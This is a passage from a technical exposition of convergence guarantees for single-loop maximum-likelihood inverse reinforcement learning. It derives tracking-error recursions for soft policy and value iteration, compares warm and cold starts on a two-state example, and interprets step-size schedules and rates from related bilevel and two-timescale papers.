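With $c=1$ this is soft policy iteration, and with a smaller $c$ the new policy stays closer to the old one. For a fixed reward and exact evaluation, the error bound is multiplied by $1-c(1-\gamma)$ at each update. At $\gamma=0.9$, halving it takes 7 updates with $c=1$ and 69 with $c=0.1$. When $c<1$, the bound also depends on the error in the starting policy's log-probabilities, so analyzing a changing reward would require tracking two errors instead of one. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function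 Approximation* (2021) proves convergence at a similar geometric rate, down to an approximation error, for Q-functions that are linear in a set of features.

A single-loop method is easy to run without proving that it converges. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) cites the example of f-IRL, which fits a reward by matching the expert's state visits. The f-IRL paper reported results from a single-loop version but gave no convergence guarantee for it.

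### Why each update shrinks the error

Fix the reward and write $\mathcal{T}$ for the soft Bellman operator,

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a;\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Adding $x$ to every entry of a table raises each log-sum-exp by exactly $x$. So if two tables $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ differ by at most $x$ in every entry, their log-sum-exps also differ by at most $x$, and after discounting, $\mathcal{T}Q_1$ and $\mathcal{T}Q_2$ differ by at most $\gamma x$. Soft value iteration therefore converges to the optimal table $Q_\theta$, which satisfies $\mathcal{T}Q_\theta=Q_\theta$.

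For soft policy iteration we also have to show that the new policy is at least as good as one application of $\mathcal{T}$ suggests. Let $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ be the operator for one evaluation sweep under policy $\pi$. It replaces the log-sum-exp with the average of $Q-\log\pi$ under $\pi$, which is never larger and is equal when $\pi$ is the softmax of $Q$. If $\pi'$ is the softmax of $Q^\pi$, then

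$$Q^\pi=\mathcal{T}^\pi Q^\pi\;\le\;\mathcal{T}Q^\pi=\mathcal{T}^{\pi'}Q^\pi.$$

A sweep under $\pi'$ thus raises the table or leaves it unchanged. Further sweeps under $\pi'$ preserve the inequality, so the table keeps rising until it converges to $Q^{\pi'}$. Hence $Q^{\pi'}\ge\mathcal{T}Q^\pi$. No policy does better than the optimal one, so

$$0\;\le\;Q_\theta-Q^{\pi'}\;\le\;\mathcal{T}Q_\theta-\mathcal{T}Q^\pi\;\le\;\gamma\,\|Q_\theta-Q^\pi\|_\infty.$$

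This is the $\gamma$-contraction for soft policy iteration. It requires no assumption about the reward's form or how quickly the effect of the starting state fades.

### Tracking a moving reward

Let $e_k=\|Q_{\theta_k}-Q_k\|_\infty$ be the tracking error at reward step $k$. The policy update reduces this error to at most $\gamma e_k$ under the old reward. Moving the reward parameters from $\theta_k$ to $\theta_{k+1}$ then changes both Q-functions. If the parameters move by a distance $x$, the optimal Q-function and the Q-function of any fixed policy each change by at most $L_qx$, so the gap between them grows by at most $2L_qx$.

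Each of the two trajectories in the gradient estimate contributes a vector of length at most $L_q$. The estimate is therefore no longer than $2L_q$, and a step of size $\alpha$ moves the parameters by at most $2\alpha L_q$. Shifting the index by one gives the recursion of Zeng and colleagues:

$$e_k\;\le\;\gamma e_{k-1}+2L_q\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|\;\le\;\gamma e_{k-1}+4\alpha L_q^2.$$

Applying it repeatedly gives

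$$e_k\;\le\;\gamma^k e_0+\frac{4\alpha L_q^2}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term comes from the initial policy and decays geometrically. The second is a plateau, where each policy update removes as much error as the next reward step can add. The tracking error averaged over $K$ reward steps is at most $e_0/(K(1-\gamma))$ plus the plateau. A smaller reward step lowers the plateau proportionally but slows progress on the reward.

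The plateau is a worst-case bound. In the two-state example, with $L_r=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, $L_q$ is 10 and the plateau is $4000\alpha$. Even a step size of 0.001 therefore gives a bound of 4, about half of $V_\theta(0)$ at the true reward.

The same argument gives a recursion for soft value iteration, which Zeng and colleagues do not analyse. The stored table does not change when the reward is updated, so only the optimal Q-function changes, and each step adds at most $2\alpha L_q^2$. The plateau is half as high as for soft policy iteration. Soft value iteration therefore has the better bound and also takes less computation, but soft policy iteration is usually far more accurate than its bound implies.

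*BiCQL-ML* (2025) alternates between a conservative form of Q-learning, which assigns low values to actions missing from the data, and a reward fit. Its convergence proof assumes that the Q-learning step returns the optimal Q-function for the current reward, so the analysis does not cover a partly optimized policy. The proof also assumes that the fitted reward is insensitive enough to changes in the Q-function for the combined update to be a contraction. The contraction of soft policy iteration, in contrast, follows from discounting alone, but it does not establish how the reward parameters converge.

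### Several policy updates per reward step

Zeng and colleagues prove their theorem for one soft policy iteration per reward step, but the argument extends easily to $m$. The updates reduce the error to at most $\gamma^m e_k$ before the reward moves, so

$$e_{k+1}\;\le\;\gamma^m e_k+4\alpha L_q^2,\qquad\text{with plateau}\quad\frac{4\alpha L_q^2}{1-\gamma^m}.$$

This is the error at the start of a round of updates. The learner computes the gradient at the end of the round, using a policy that is the softmax of the Q-function from the last evaluation. By then, $m-1$ updates have already reduced the error in that Q-function. The log-probabilities of two softmax policies differ by at most twice the largest gap between their Q-functions, so once the recursion has settled,

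$$\|\log\pi_{k+1}-\log\pi_{\theta_k}\|_\infty\;\le\;2\gamma^{m-1}\,\frac{4\alpha L_q^2}{1-\gamma^m}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, going from one policy update to ten cuts this bound about 17-fold but takes ten times the work on the policy. Most of the reduction comes from the plateau, which falls about 6.5-fold, and the rest comes from the factor $\gamma^{m-1}$.

The learner could instead use the same number of policy updates with smaller reward steps. With one update per step and a tenth of the step size, it takes ten times as many reward steps to cover the same distance, and the bound falls exactly tenfold. At $\gamma=0.99$, ten updates per step at the original step size cut the bound about 10.5-fold, so the two options are almost equal. Extra policy updates lower the bound clearly more than smaller steps only when their number is comparable to the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Smaller reward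 steps need more trajectories, which matters if simulation is slow, but they average out more of the sampling noise.

### Keeping or resetting the policy

All of these bounds assume a warm start, in which each update begins from the policy or values of the previous reward step. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) calls this a widely used strategy in bilevel optimization and reports that it greatly reduces the number of inner iterations needed for a given accuracy. The reduction follows from the recursion, because the old policy is still nearly optimal after a small reward step.

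If the learner resets the policy before each reward step, the error at the start of every round is some number $C$ that depends on the initial policy and the current reward but not on the step size. After $m$ updates, the contraction guarantees a log-policy error of at most $2\gamma^{m-1}C$. With $C=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 after 74 updates, which the learner has to repeat at every reward step, making the algorithm a nested loop. With a warm start, one update per reward step can reach the same accuracy, provided the reward steps are small enough.

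With too few updates, a cold-started algorithm can also converge to the wrong reward. Recall the example in which the agent chooses between staying in state 0 and going to state 1, where it earns $\theta$. State 1 has only one action, so it is enough to store $V(0)$ and set $V(1)=\theta+0.9\,V(0)$. The gap between the Q-values of "go" and "stay" is then

$$\Delta=0.9\,\big(V(1)-V(0)\big)=0.9\,\big(\theta-0.1\,V(0)\big).$$

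The expert has $\theta=1$ and $\Delta\approx0.18773$, so it chooses "go" with probability 0.547. The expected gradient estimate is zero whenever the learner's policy has the same gap.

Suppose the learner resets $V(0)$ to zero and makes one value-style backup before each reward step. Its gap is $0.9\,\theta$, which matches the expert's at $\theta\approx0.21$. The estimated gradient is positive below this value and negative above it, so the learner settles there. Its policy matches the expert's exactly, but the reward is almost 80 percent too low. An agent that fully optimized this reward would choose "go" with probability 0.42. Neither a smaller step size nor more demonstrations would help. If the learner instead resets both stored values to zero, one backup gives equal Q-values for both actions whatever the reward, and $\theta$ rises forever.

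Soft policy iteration from a uniform policy does much better. Evaluating the uniform policy gives $V(0)=(\log2+0.45\,\theta)/0.145$, and substituting this into the formula for the gap gives

$$\Delta=0.62069\,\theta-0.43023.$$

This matches the expert's gap at $\theta\approx0.996$. The evaluation covers enough future steps to include the entropy the agent loses by going to state 1, which the single backup from zero leaves out.

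| Policy updates before each reward step | Resting value of $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| One value-style backup from $V(0)=0$ | 0.21 |
| Ten value-style backups from $V(0)=0$ | 0.76 |
| One soft policy iteration from uniform | 0.996 |
| One update of either kind, warm-started | 1 |

The warm-started learner avoids this problem because its reward can't settle while its policy is still changing. If neither the reward nor the policy changes from one step to the next, the policy is the softmax of its own soft Q-function, which therefore solves the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so the policy is optimal for the current reward and the gradient has no bias. The reward can therefore stop changing only if the true likelihood gradient is zero. The same argument holds for warm-started soft value iteration and for the partial updates of Cen and colleagues, which also leave only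 the optimal policy unchanged.

The argument shows that the expected updates can stop only at stationary points of the likelihood, though these may be poor local maxima. It also assumes exact evaluation and a policy class that contains the optimum. A real run uses sampled trajectories, so with a constant step size the reward keeps fluctuating and some tracking error remains. The warm-started learner can reduce that error by taking smaller steps, whereas the cold-started learner needs more policy updates.

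### A guarantee with a growing inner loop

The distinction between warm and cold starts also affects how to read a published proof. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that interacts with the expert while inferring the expert's reward. In one example, a robot opens doors for a person in a maze without knowing where the person wants to go. Unlike in ordinary ML-IRL, the inner problem fits the expert's reward by maximum likelihood, and the outer problem adjusts a second reward function to maximize the learner's return under the resulting joint policy. The inner variable is therefore a reward parameter, and the learner computes policies separately with multi-agent reinforcement learning.

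At outer iteration $k$, the theorem prescribes

$$t_k=\left\lceil\frac{(k+1)^{1/4}}{2}\right\rceil$$

inner gradient steps. This is 5 steps after ten thousand outer iterations and 16 after a million. With an outer step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, the average squared hypergradient over $K$ iterations falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$.

The inner loop grows because the proof does not use the warm start. The algorithm carries the expert's reward parameter over from one outer iteration to the next, which should keep the starting parameter close to the solution. The proof bounds the inner error by a geometric factor times the distance between the two, but without a bound showing that this distance is small, only more inner steps can drive the error bound to zero, as in the cold-start calculation. A tracking argument would probably allow a fixed number of steps, since the outer parameter also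 moves slowly here.

The number of inner steps grows so slowly that the theorem guarantees little for runs of practical length. If the steepest curvature of the inner loss is 100 times the shallowest, each inner step multiplies the bound on the distance by 99/101. Even after a million outer iterations, the 16 inner steps reduce that bound by only about 27 percent. The total error still stays bounded as $K$ grows, which is enough for the stated rate, but the constant is very large.

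Mao and colleagues assume the negative log-likelihood is convex and add a quadratic penalty to make it strongly convex. Convexity holds for linear rewards under the standard likelihood, but their theorem allows any reward function with four continuous derivatives. With a neural-network reward, the inner loss may have several minima, and the geometric factor then has no general justification.

### Soft policy iteration is nearly exact close to the optimum

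One soft policy iteration from a uniform policy brought the resting point to within half a percent of the true reward. The $\gamma$-contraction does not explain this, since at $\gamma=0.9$ it guarantees only a 10% reduction in error.

Cen and colleagues prove that soft policy iteration converges quadratically once it is close to the optimal policy. From then on, each error is at most a constant times the square of the previous one, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each update. Reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ then takes on the order of $\log\log(1/\epsilon)$ updates instead of $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

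A direct calculation, not taken from their paper, gives an explicit constant and extends the result to a moving reward. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero only when they are equal. The soft value that a policy loses relative to the optimum is its total discounted KL divergence from the optimal policy along the way:

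$$V_\theta(s)-V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

This holds because $Q_\theta-\log\pi_\theta$ equals $V_\theta$ for every action, so its average under $\pi$ is also $V_\theta$. Subtracting the corresponding formula for $V^\pi$ leaves the KL divergence in the current state plus the discounted loss from the next state on.

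For two softmax policies, this divergence is quadratic in the difference between their Q-values. If the differences for the actions in a state all lie in an interval of width $w$, the divergence is at most $w^2/8$. At reward step $k$, the current policy is the softmax of $Q_{k-1}$ and the optimal one is the softmax of $Q_{\theta_k}$. The differences between these tables consist of the old tracking error, which lies between 0 and $e_{k-1}$, and the change in the optimal Q-function, which is at most $2\alpha L_q^2$ in either direction. The width is thus at most $e_{k-1}+4\alpha L_q^2$, and summing over discounted time gives

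$$e_k\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{8(1-\gamma)}\Big(e_{k-1}+4\alpha L_q^2\Big)^2.$$

With a fixed reward, this bound improves on the linear one when the error is below $8(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.8 at $\gamma=0.9$ but only 0.08 at $\gamma=0.99$. Using the smaller bound at each update reduces the earlier cold-start calculation from 74 updates to 31. The first 24 bring the error from 10 down to 0.8.

With a moving reward, the difference is larger. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and each reward step adds at most $4\alpha L_q^2=0.01$ to the linear bound. The linear bound levels off at 0.1, while the quadratic recursion settles at about 0.000115. For small steps, this settled error scales with $\alpha^2$, so halving the step size cuts it to a quarter. The gradient bias is at most proportional to the tracking error, so its bound shrinks at the same rate.

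Soft value iteration has no such phase. If every entry in the stored table is too low by $x$, the next backup leaves every entry too low by exactly $\gamma x$, however small $x$ is. An error shared by all entries doesn't affect the policy, but errors that do affect it generally shrink geometrically as well. In the two-state example, near the true reward, each backup removes about 15 percent of the error in $V(0)$.

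Suppose the reward in that example rises by 0.01 per step as it passes $\theta=1$, and that both methods use warm starts:

| One update per reward step | Error in $V(0)$ before the update | Size of the gradient bias |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value iteration | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Soft policy iteration | 0.00003 | 0.000003 |

The linear bound on the tracking error of soft policy iteration at this speed is 2, which is tens of thousands of times too large.

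The comparison somewhat favors soft policy iteration, because each iteration includes an exact policy evaluation. About 45 value backups per reward step would give the same accuracy here, and evaluating a policy by repeated sweeps may well take more computation than that. Soft policy iteration is better when the learner can solve the evaluation equations directly or start the sweeps from the previous values. If evaluation takes a lot of computation, a moderate number of warm-started value backups may be just as good.

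## Setting the reward step size and reading the convergence rate

The main theorem in Zeng et al. (2022) gives the convergence rate that results from trading off a small tracking error against fast progress on the reward.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem covers the algorithm with one exact soft policy iteration and one pair of sampled trajectories per reward step. The user decides on the number of reward steps $K$ in advance and keeps the same step size throughout the run:

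$$\alpha=\frac{\alpha_0}{K^{\sigma}},\qquad \alpha_0>0,\quad 0<\sigma<1.$$

The theorem then bounds two averages over the run, one for the policy and one for the reward:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\log\pi_{k+1}-\log\pi_{\theta_k}\|_\infty=O(K^{-1})+O(K^{-\sigma}),$$

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2=O(K^{-\sigma})+O(K^{-1+\sigma})+O(K^{-1}).$$

Here $O(K^{-\sigma})$ means at most a constant times $K^{-\sigma}$. With $\sigma=1/2$, both averages fall at least as fast as $1/\sqrt K$. Zeng and colleagues believe this was the first finite-time guarantee for IRL with nonlinear rewards.

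The first of their two assumptions is ergodicity, which means that under every policy, the agent can get from any state to any other, does not move in a fixed cycle, and is influenced by its starting state at a rate that decays geometrically. They say every Markov chain with finitely many states has this property, but some do not. In the two-state example, an agent that always chooses "go" alternates between the states forever, and one that always chooses "stay" never reaches state 1. Softmax policies avoid both extremes, but the starting state's influence decays more slowly as the probability of "go" approaches 1. The proof uses ergodicity only to obtain the constant $C_d$, which bounds how far a policy change can shift the agent's visits. The earlier argument that matches two agents step by step gives such a bound without ergodicity.

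The second assumption is that the reward's gradient with respect to its parameters has norm at most $L_r$, and that this gradient changes by at most $L_g$ times the distance between any two parameter values. A linear reward with bounded features satisfies both conditions, with $L_g=0$. A neural network generally needs bounded weights and smooth activation functions to satisfy them. The reward networks in the paper's experiments use ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

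Zeng withdrew the arXiv copy of the paper on 31 October 2022, less than four weeks after posting it. The arXiv entry lists no reason. The version in the NeurIPS 2022 proceedings remains published. The journal *Operations Research* published the longer 2024 paper, which also has a finite-time guarantee, in its 2025 volume.

### Where the three terms come from

The proof follows the likelihood from one reward step to the next. Under the two assumptions, the likelihood gradient changes by at most $L_c$ times the distance that $\theta$ moves, where

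$$L_c=\frac{2L_qL_rC_d\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2L_g}{1-\gamma}.$$

A step of $\alpha g_k$ therefore changes the likelihood by almost what the gradient predicts, with a quadratic correction:

$$L(\theta_{k+1})\ge L(\theta_k)+\alpha\langle\nabla L(\theta_k),g_k\rangle-\tfrac{L_c}{2}\alpha^2\|g_k\|^2.$$

The gradient estimate is no longer than $2L_q$, so the correction is at most $2L_cL_q^2\alpha^2$. In expectation, $g_k$ equals the true gradient plus the bias $b_k$, and the inner product becomes $\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2+\langle\nabla L(\theta_k),b_k\rangle$. The true gradient is also no longer than $2L_q$, and the bias is at most $2L_qC_d\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}$ times the tracking error $e_k$. The bias can thus reduce the inner product by at most $C_1e_k$, with $C_1=4C_dL_q^2\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}$. Rearranging gives

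$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2\le\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_{k+1})-L(\theta_k)]+\alpha C_1\mathbb{E}[e_k]+2L_cL_q^2\alpha^2.$$

Now add this up over all $K$ steps and divide by $\alpha K$. The likelihood differences cancel except for the first and last values, and the last is never positive because it is an average of log-probabilities. The tracking recursion bounds the average of $e_k$. The result is

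$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2\le\frac{-L(\theta_0)}{\alpha K}+\frac{C_1e_0}{K(1-\gamma)}+\frac{4C_1L_q^2}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha+2L_cL_q^2\,\alpha.$$

Substituting $\alpha=\alpha_0K^{-\sigma}$ gives the theorem's three orders:

| Source of the error | Size in the bound | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the likelihood still has to climb | $-L(\theta_0)/(\alpha K)$ | $K^{-1+\sigma}$ |
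| Error of the initial policy | $C_1e_0/(K(1-\gamma))$ | $K^{-1}$ |
| Tracking error caused by the moving reward | $4C_1L_q^2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ | $K^{-\sigma}$ |
| Sampling noise and curvature | $2L_cL_q^2\alpha$ | $K^{-\sigma}$ |

The slowest-decaying term in the bound determines the rate. With $\sigma=3/4$, the reward steps are short enough for the policy to track the reward closely, but the likelihood increases slowly and the bound falls only as $K^{-1/4}$. With $\sigma=1/4$, the reward moves fast enough, but the tracking and noise terms fall only as $K^{-1/4}$. The exponents $-\sigma$ and $-1+\sigma$ are equal at $\sigma=1/2$, which gives the best rate, $K^{-1/2}$.

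### The price of an unfinished policy

If an oracle supplied the optimal policy for every reward, the learner would be doing ordinary stochastic gradient ascent. The bias would be zero and both terms with $C_1$ would vanish, leaving

$$\frac{-L(\theta_0)}{\alpha K}+2L_cL_q^2\,\alpha,$$

which still falls as $K^{-1/2}$ at best. The unfinished policy therefore affects only the constants.

The constants can be large. For a linear reward, the tracking term is exactly $4/(1-\gamma)$ times the noise term. When each method uses its best step size, the number of reward steps needed to reach a given bound is proportional to the total coefficient of $\alpha$. The single loop therefore needs 41 times as many steps as the oracle at $\gamma=0.9$, and 401 times as many at $\gamma=0.99$.

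The bound doesn't show that a single loop saves policy updates. With ten warm-started policy updates per reward step at $\gamma=0.9$, the factor of 41 falls to about 3.4. This takes about 34 policy updates for each reward step of the oracle method, compared with 41 for the single loop, and the learner samples about a twelfth as many trajectories.

Much of this penalty comes from the proof. It multiplies the bias by the largest possible gradient, $2L_q$, even near a solution, where the true gradient is small. A standard inequality avoids this:

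$$-\langle\nabla L,b_k\rangle\le\tfrac12\|\nabla L\|^2+\tfrac12\|b_k\|^2.$$

We can move the first term on the right to the other side of the main inequality, which doubles the remaining terms. The bias then enters only through its square. Since the bias is at most proportional to $\alpha$ once the initial error has become negligible, its square is of order $\alpha^2$, or $1/K$ when $\sigma=1/2$. In a long enough run, sampling noise limits the rate and the unfinished policy has little effect. This argument also works for warm-started soft value iteration.

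For soft policy iteration, the quadratic recursion from the previous section helps at much larger step sizes. With $L_r=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=10^{-4}$, the linear recursion bounds the long-run tracking error by 0.4, while the quadratic one bounds it by about 0.002. In the bias bound that does not depend on the number of states, the tracking term then adds about a fifth to the noise term under the quadratic recursion, whereas it multiplies the noise term by 41 under the linear one.

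### Two timescales with only one small step size

The algorithm is a form of two-timescale stochastic approximation, in which two sets of parameters change together, one much faster than the other. *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997) uses differential equations to analyse the long-run behaviour of such schemes. The slow parameters are nearly constant relative to the fast ones, so the fast parameters approach the equilibrium for the slow parameters' current values. The slow parameters then move almost as if the fast ones were always at that equilibrium. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) studies the same algorithm with martingale methods.

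The classical way to separate the speeds is to give each variable its own step size and let their ratio go to zero. Hong, Wai and colleagues (2022), in *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization*, derived the convergence rate of this method when the inner problem is strongly convex, meaning its objective curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. They write $\alpha$ for the outer step size and $\beta$ for the inner one. They minimize both objectives, so a concave likelihood corresponds to their convex case.

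| Outer objective | Outer step $\alpha$ | Inner step $\beta$ | Outer error after $K$ steps | What the error measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | $k^{-1}$ | $k^{-2/3}$ | $K^{-2/3}$ | Squared distance to the optimum |
| Convex | $K^{-3/4}$ | $K^{-1/2}$ | $K^{-1/4}$ | Gap in the objective |
| Possibly nonconvex | $K^{-3/5}$ | $K^{-2/5}$ | $K^{-2/5}$ | Squared gradient, if unconstrained |

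In the first row, the step sizes shrink during the run, and $k$ is the number of iterations so far. In the other two rows, the user chooses constant step sizes based on the planned run length $K$.

The exponents in the last row come from balancing three error terms. The inner variable takes noisy gradient steps, which leave a squared error of order $\beta$. The outer variable moves about $\alpha$ per step while the inner one closes a fraction of about $\beta$ of its remaining gap, so the inner variable lags by about $\alpha/\beta$, which adds a squared error of about $\alpha^2/\beta^2$. These two errors are equal when $\alpha=\beta^{3/2}$. The outer problem adds a third term, $1/(\alpha K)$, and setting it equal to $\beta$ gives $\beta=K^{-2/5}$ and $\alpha=K^{-3/5}$.

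The separation between the step sizes is fairly mild in practice. Over a million steps, $\alpha$ is about 1/16 of $\beta$, apart from constants. Hong and colleagues' single-loop method requires on the order of $\epsilon^{-5/2}$ samples for each of the inner and outer problems to bring the squared gradient down to $\epsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor. An earlier double-loop method required $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples for the inner problem and $\epsilon^{-2}$ for the outer one, so the single loop uses fewer inner samples but more outer ones.

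In Zeng and colleagues' analysis of ML-IRL, only the reward step size has to shrink. Each soft policy iteration is a full-size update, and because of discounting it removes at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the error however long the run lasts. Full-size updates are possible because the theorem assumes exact policy evaluation, which leaves no inner noise to average out. The bound on the squared gradient therefore shrinks as $K^{-1/2}$, compared with $K^{-2/5}$ for the general two-timescale method. Cutting the bound tenfold takes 100 times as many steps with ML-IRL and 316 times as many with the general method.

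### When the bias vanishes

The theorem uses a constant step size within each run, so the bound on the bias stops falling once the bound on the tracking error plateaus. The bias vanishes only in the sense that a run planned to be longer uses a smaller step size, which lowers the plateau. Extending a finished run at the old step size does not lower the plateau.

With step sizes $\alpha_k$ that shrink during the run, the bias vanishes within a single run. Applying the tracking recursion repeatedly gives

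$$e_k\le\gamma^ke_0+4L_q^2\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{k-1-j}\alpha_j.$$

The sum weights recent steps most heavily. If $\alpha_k$ goes to zero at any rate, the tracking error and the gradient bias also go to zero, because the powers of $\gamma$ shrink the contribution of old, large steps and the recent steps are small. When $\alpha_k$ changes slowly, the bound on the tracking error stays close to $4\alpha_kL_q^2/(1-\gamma)$.

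A vanishing bias can still push the reward a long way if it vanishes too slowly. The total push is at most proportional to $\sum_k\alpha_ke_k$. For step sizes that never increase, the recursion gives

$$\sum_{k\ge0}\alpha_ke_k\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\alpha_0e_0+4L_q^2\sum_{k\ge0}\alpha_k^2\Big),$$

where $\alpha_0$ is now simply the first step size. The total push is therefore finite if the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. The step sizes themselves should have an infinite sum, since otherwise the reward might stop before it reaches a solution. Steps proportional to $(k+1)^{-p}$ meet both conditions when $1/2<p\le1$.

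Summing the likelihood inequality with such steps shows that $\sum_k\alpha_k\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2$ is finite. Because the step sizes sum to infinity, the expected squared gradient must come arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

Keeping the accumulated bias finite slows convergence. For $p$ between 1/2 and 1, the same argument bounds the step-weighted average of the squared gradient by a multiple of $K^{-(1-p)}$, which is $K^{-1/4}$ at $p=3/4$. At $p=1/2$, the sum of squares grows like $\log K$ and the rate is $K^{-1/2}\log K$. This schedule is convenient when the run length is unknown, since its rate is only a logarithmic factor worse than that of the theorem's constant step.

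If the step size is the same for every run length, the bound levels off above zero as runs get longer, because sampling noise keeps changing the reward. With exact expected gradients, these changes would shrink to zero near a solution, so the tracking error would too.

### Whether the reward stays bounded

The gradient can vanish without the reward parameters converging. Suppose every demonstration in the two-state example shows the expert choosing "go" at every opportunity. The expert then makes 4.74 discounted visits to state 1, more than a softmax policy makes under any finite reward. The expected gradient is therefore always positive, and $\theta$ grows without limit while the gradient shrinks towards zero. This run satisfies the theorem without ever producing a final reward.

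Borkar's original theorem assumed that the parameters stay bounded and that the noise is independent from step to step. In reinforcement learning, successive samples often come from one continuing trajectory and are correlated, which is called Markovian noise. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves boundedness and convergence with probability one under such noise. Earlier methods often projected the parameters back into a fixed region after each update, but this result doesn't require that. The central step of the proof is to show that the fast parameters can't grow much larger than the largest value the slow parameters have reached so far.

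The theorem allows step sizes that decay as powers of the step number, with both exponents above 1/2 and at most 1, and the larger exponent for the slow variable. It gives no convergence rate. It also requires the slow variable to have a single equilibrium that attracts it from every starting point, which rules out a neural-network reward with several stationary points.

Even with a linear reward, the result doesn't apply directly to ML-IRL. It assumes that the noise comes from a fixed Markov chain, while the trajectories in ML-IRL come from a policy that keeps changing. The proof of boundedness also needs a restoring force that grows in proportion to the slow parameters when they become large. The ML-IRL gradient has norm at most $2L_q$, so it can't provide this force. Adding a quadratic penalty on $\theta$ to the likelihood would provide it and stop the drift in the example above, but would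 also pull the estimated reward towards zero.

Mahadevan and colleagues also point out that an earlier convergence proof confuses boundedness in expectation with boundedness in individual runs, an easy mistake to make when reading guarantees like these. Suppose $x_n$ equals $\sqrt n$ with probability $1/n$ and is zero otherwise, independently for each $n$. The expected value of $x_n^2$ is always 1, yet almost every run contains infinitely many nonzero values, which grow without limit. The ML-IRL theorem also concerns expectations, so individual runs may do considerably worse.

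### What the rate guarantees

The 2022 theorem bounds the average squared gradient over all $K$ iterates. People usually keep the last iterate, whose squared gradient could be larger than the average. Choosing one of the $K$ iterates uniformly at random gives a reward that the theorem does cover, because its expected squared gradient equals the average. Hong and colleagues state their nonconvex result for such a random iterate. If the average is 0.0001, the chosen iterate has a squared gradient above 0.001 with probability at most 10 percent. The iterate with the smallest gradient would be a better choice, but to identify it the learner would need an accurate policy for each candidate.

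Zeng and colleagues state that their algorithm reaches an $\epsilon$-approximate stationary solution in $O(\epsilon^{-2})$ policy and reward updates, where $\epsilon$ bounds the squared length of the gradient. Many optimization papers use $\epsilon$ for the length of the gradient, and on that scale the same theorem gives $O(\epsilon^{-4})$, so halving the length takes 16 times as many steps. The general nonconvex result of Hong and colleagues becomes $O(\epsilon^{-5})$ on this scale. Comparing two published rates requires checking which quantity each one bounds and what counts as a step. In ML-IRL, for example, each policy update includes a complete policy evaluation.

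The reward error implied by a small gradient depends on the curvature of the likelihood. Near the true reward in the two-state example, the gradient changes by about 0.6 for each unit of $\theta$, so a gradient of 0.01 means a reward error of about 0.017. If the likelihood is flatter, the same gradient can mean a much larger error. For linear rewards, where every stationary point is a global optimum, the likelihood falls short of its maximum by at most the gradient norm times the distance to an optimal parameter, but the theorem does not bound that distance.

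Finally, the $O$ notation hides very large constants. Written out for a linear reward, the tracking term is

$$\frac{16\,C_d\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}\,L_r^4}{(1-\gamma)^5}\,\alpha.$$

Increasing $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the tracking term by 100,000. The initial likelihood gap can also grow tenfold, so the number of steps needed for a given bound can rise by a factor of a million. The matching argument removes $C_d$ and the square root, which eliminates the growth with the number of states and actions, but it adds another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, making the tracking term $8L_r^4\alpha/(1-\gamma)^6$.

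Because of the factor $L_r^4$, a step size can only be judged relative to the scale of the features. For example, measuring distances in metres instead of kilometres multiplies the corresponding feature by 1,000 and calls for a much smaller step.

### The bound and the actual error

To bring the earlier tracking bound of 4 (at $L_r=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.001$) down to 0.01, the step size has to satisfy

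$$\frac{4\alpha\cdot10^2}{0.1}=0.01,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\alpha=2.5\times10^{-6}.$$

Under the schedule $\alpha=\alpha_0/\sqrt K$ with $\alpha_0=1$, this step size corresponds to a run of $K=1.6\times10^{11}$ reward steps. A smaller $\alpha_0$ would allow a shorter run with the same tracking bound, but the likelihood would have fewer steps in which to increase.

The two-state example shows how far these numbers are from typical behaviour. Start with $\theta=0$ and a uniform policy, keep $\alpha=0.001$, and use the expected gradient at each step:

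| Reward step $k$ | $\theta_k$ | Bound on the tracking error | Actual tracking error | Size of the gradient bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.538 | 0.00017 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.0014 | 0.884 | 0.00000016 | 0.00000002 |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 1.196 | 0.00000017 | 0.00000002 |

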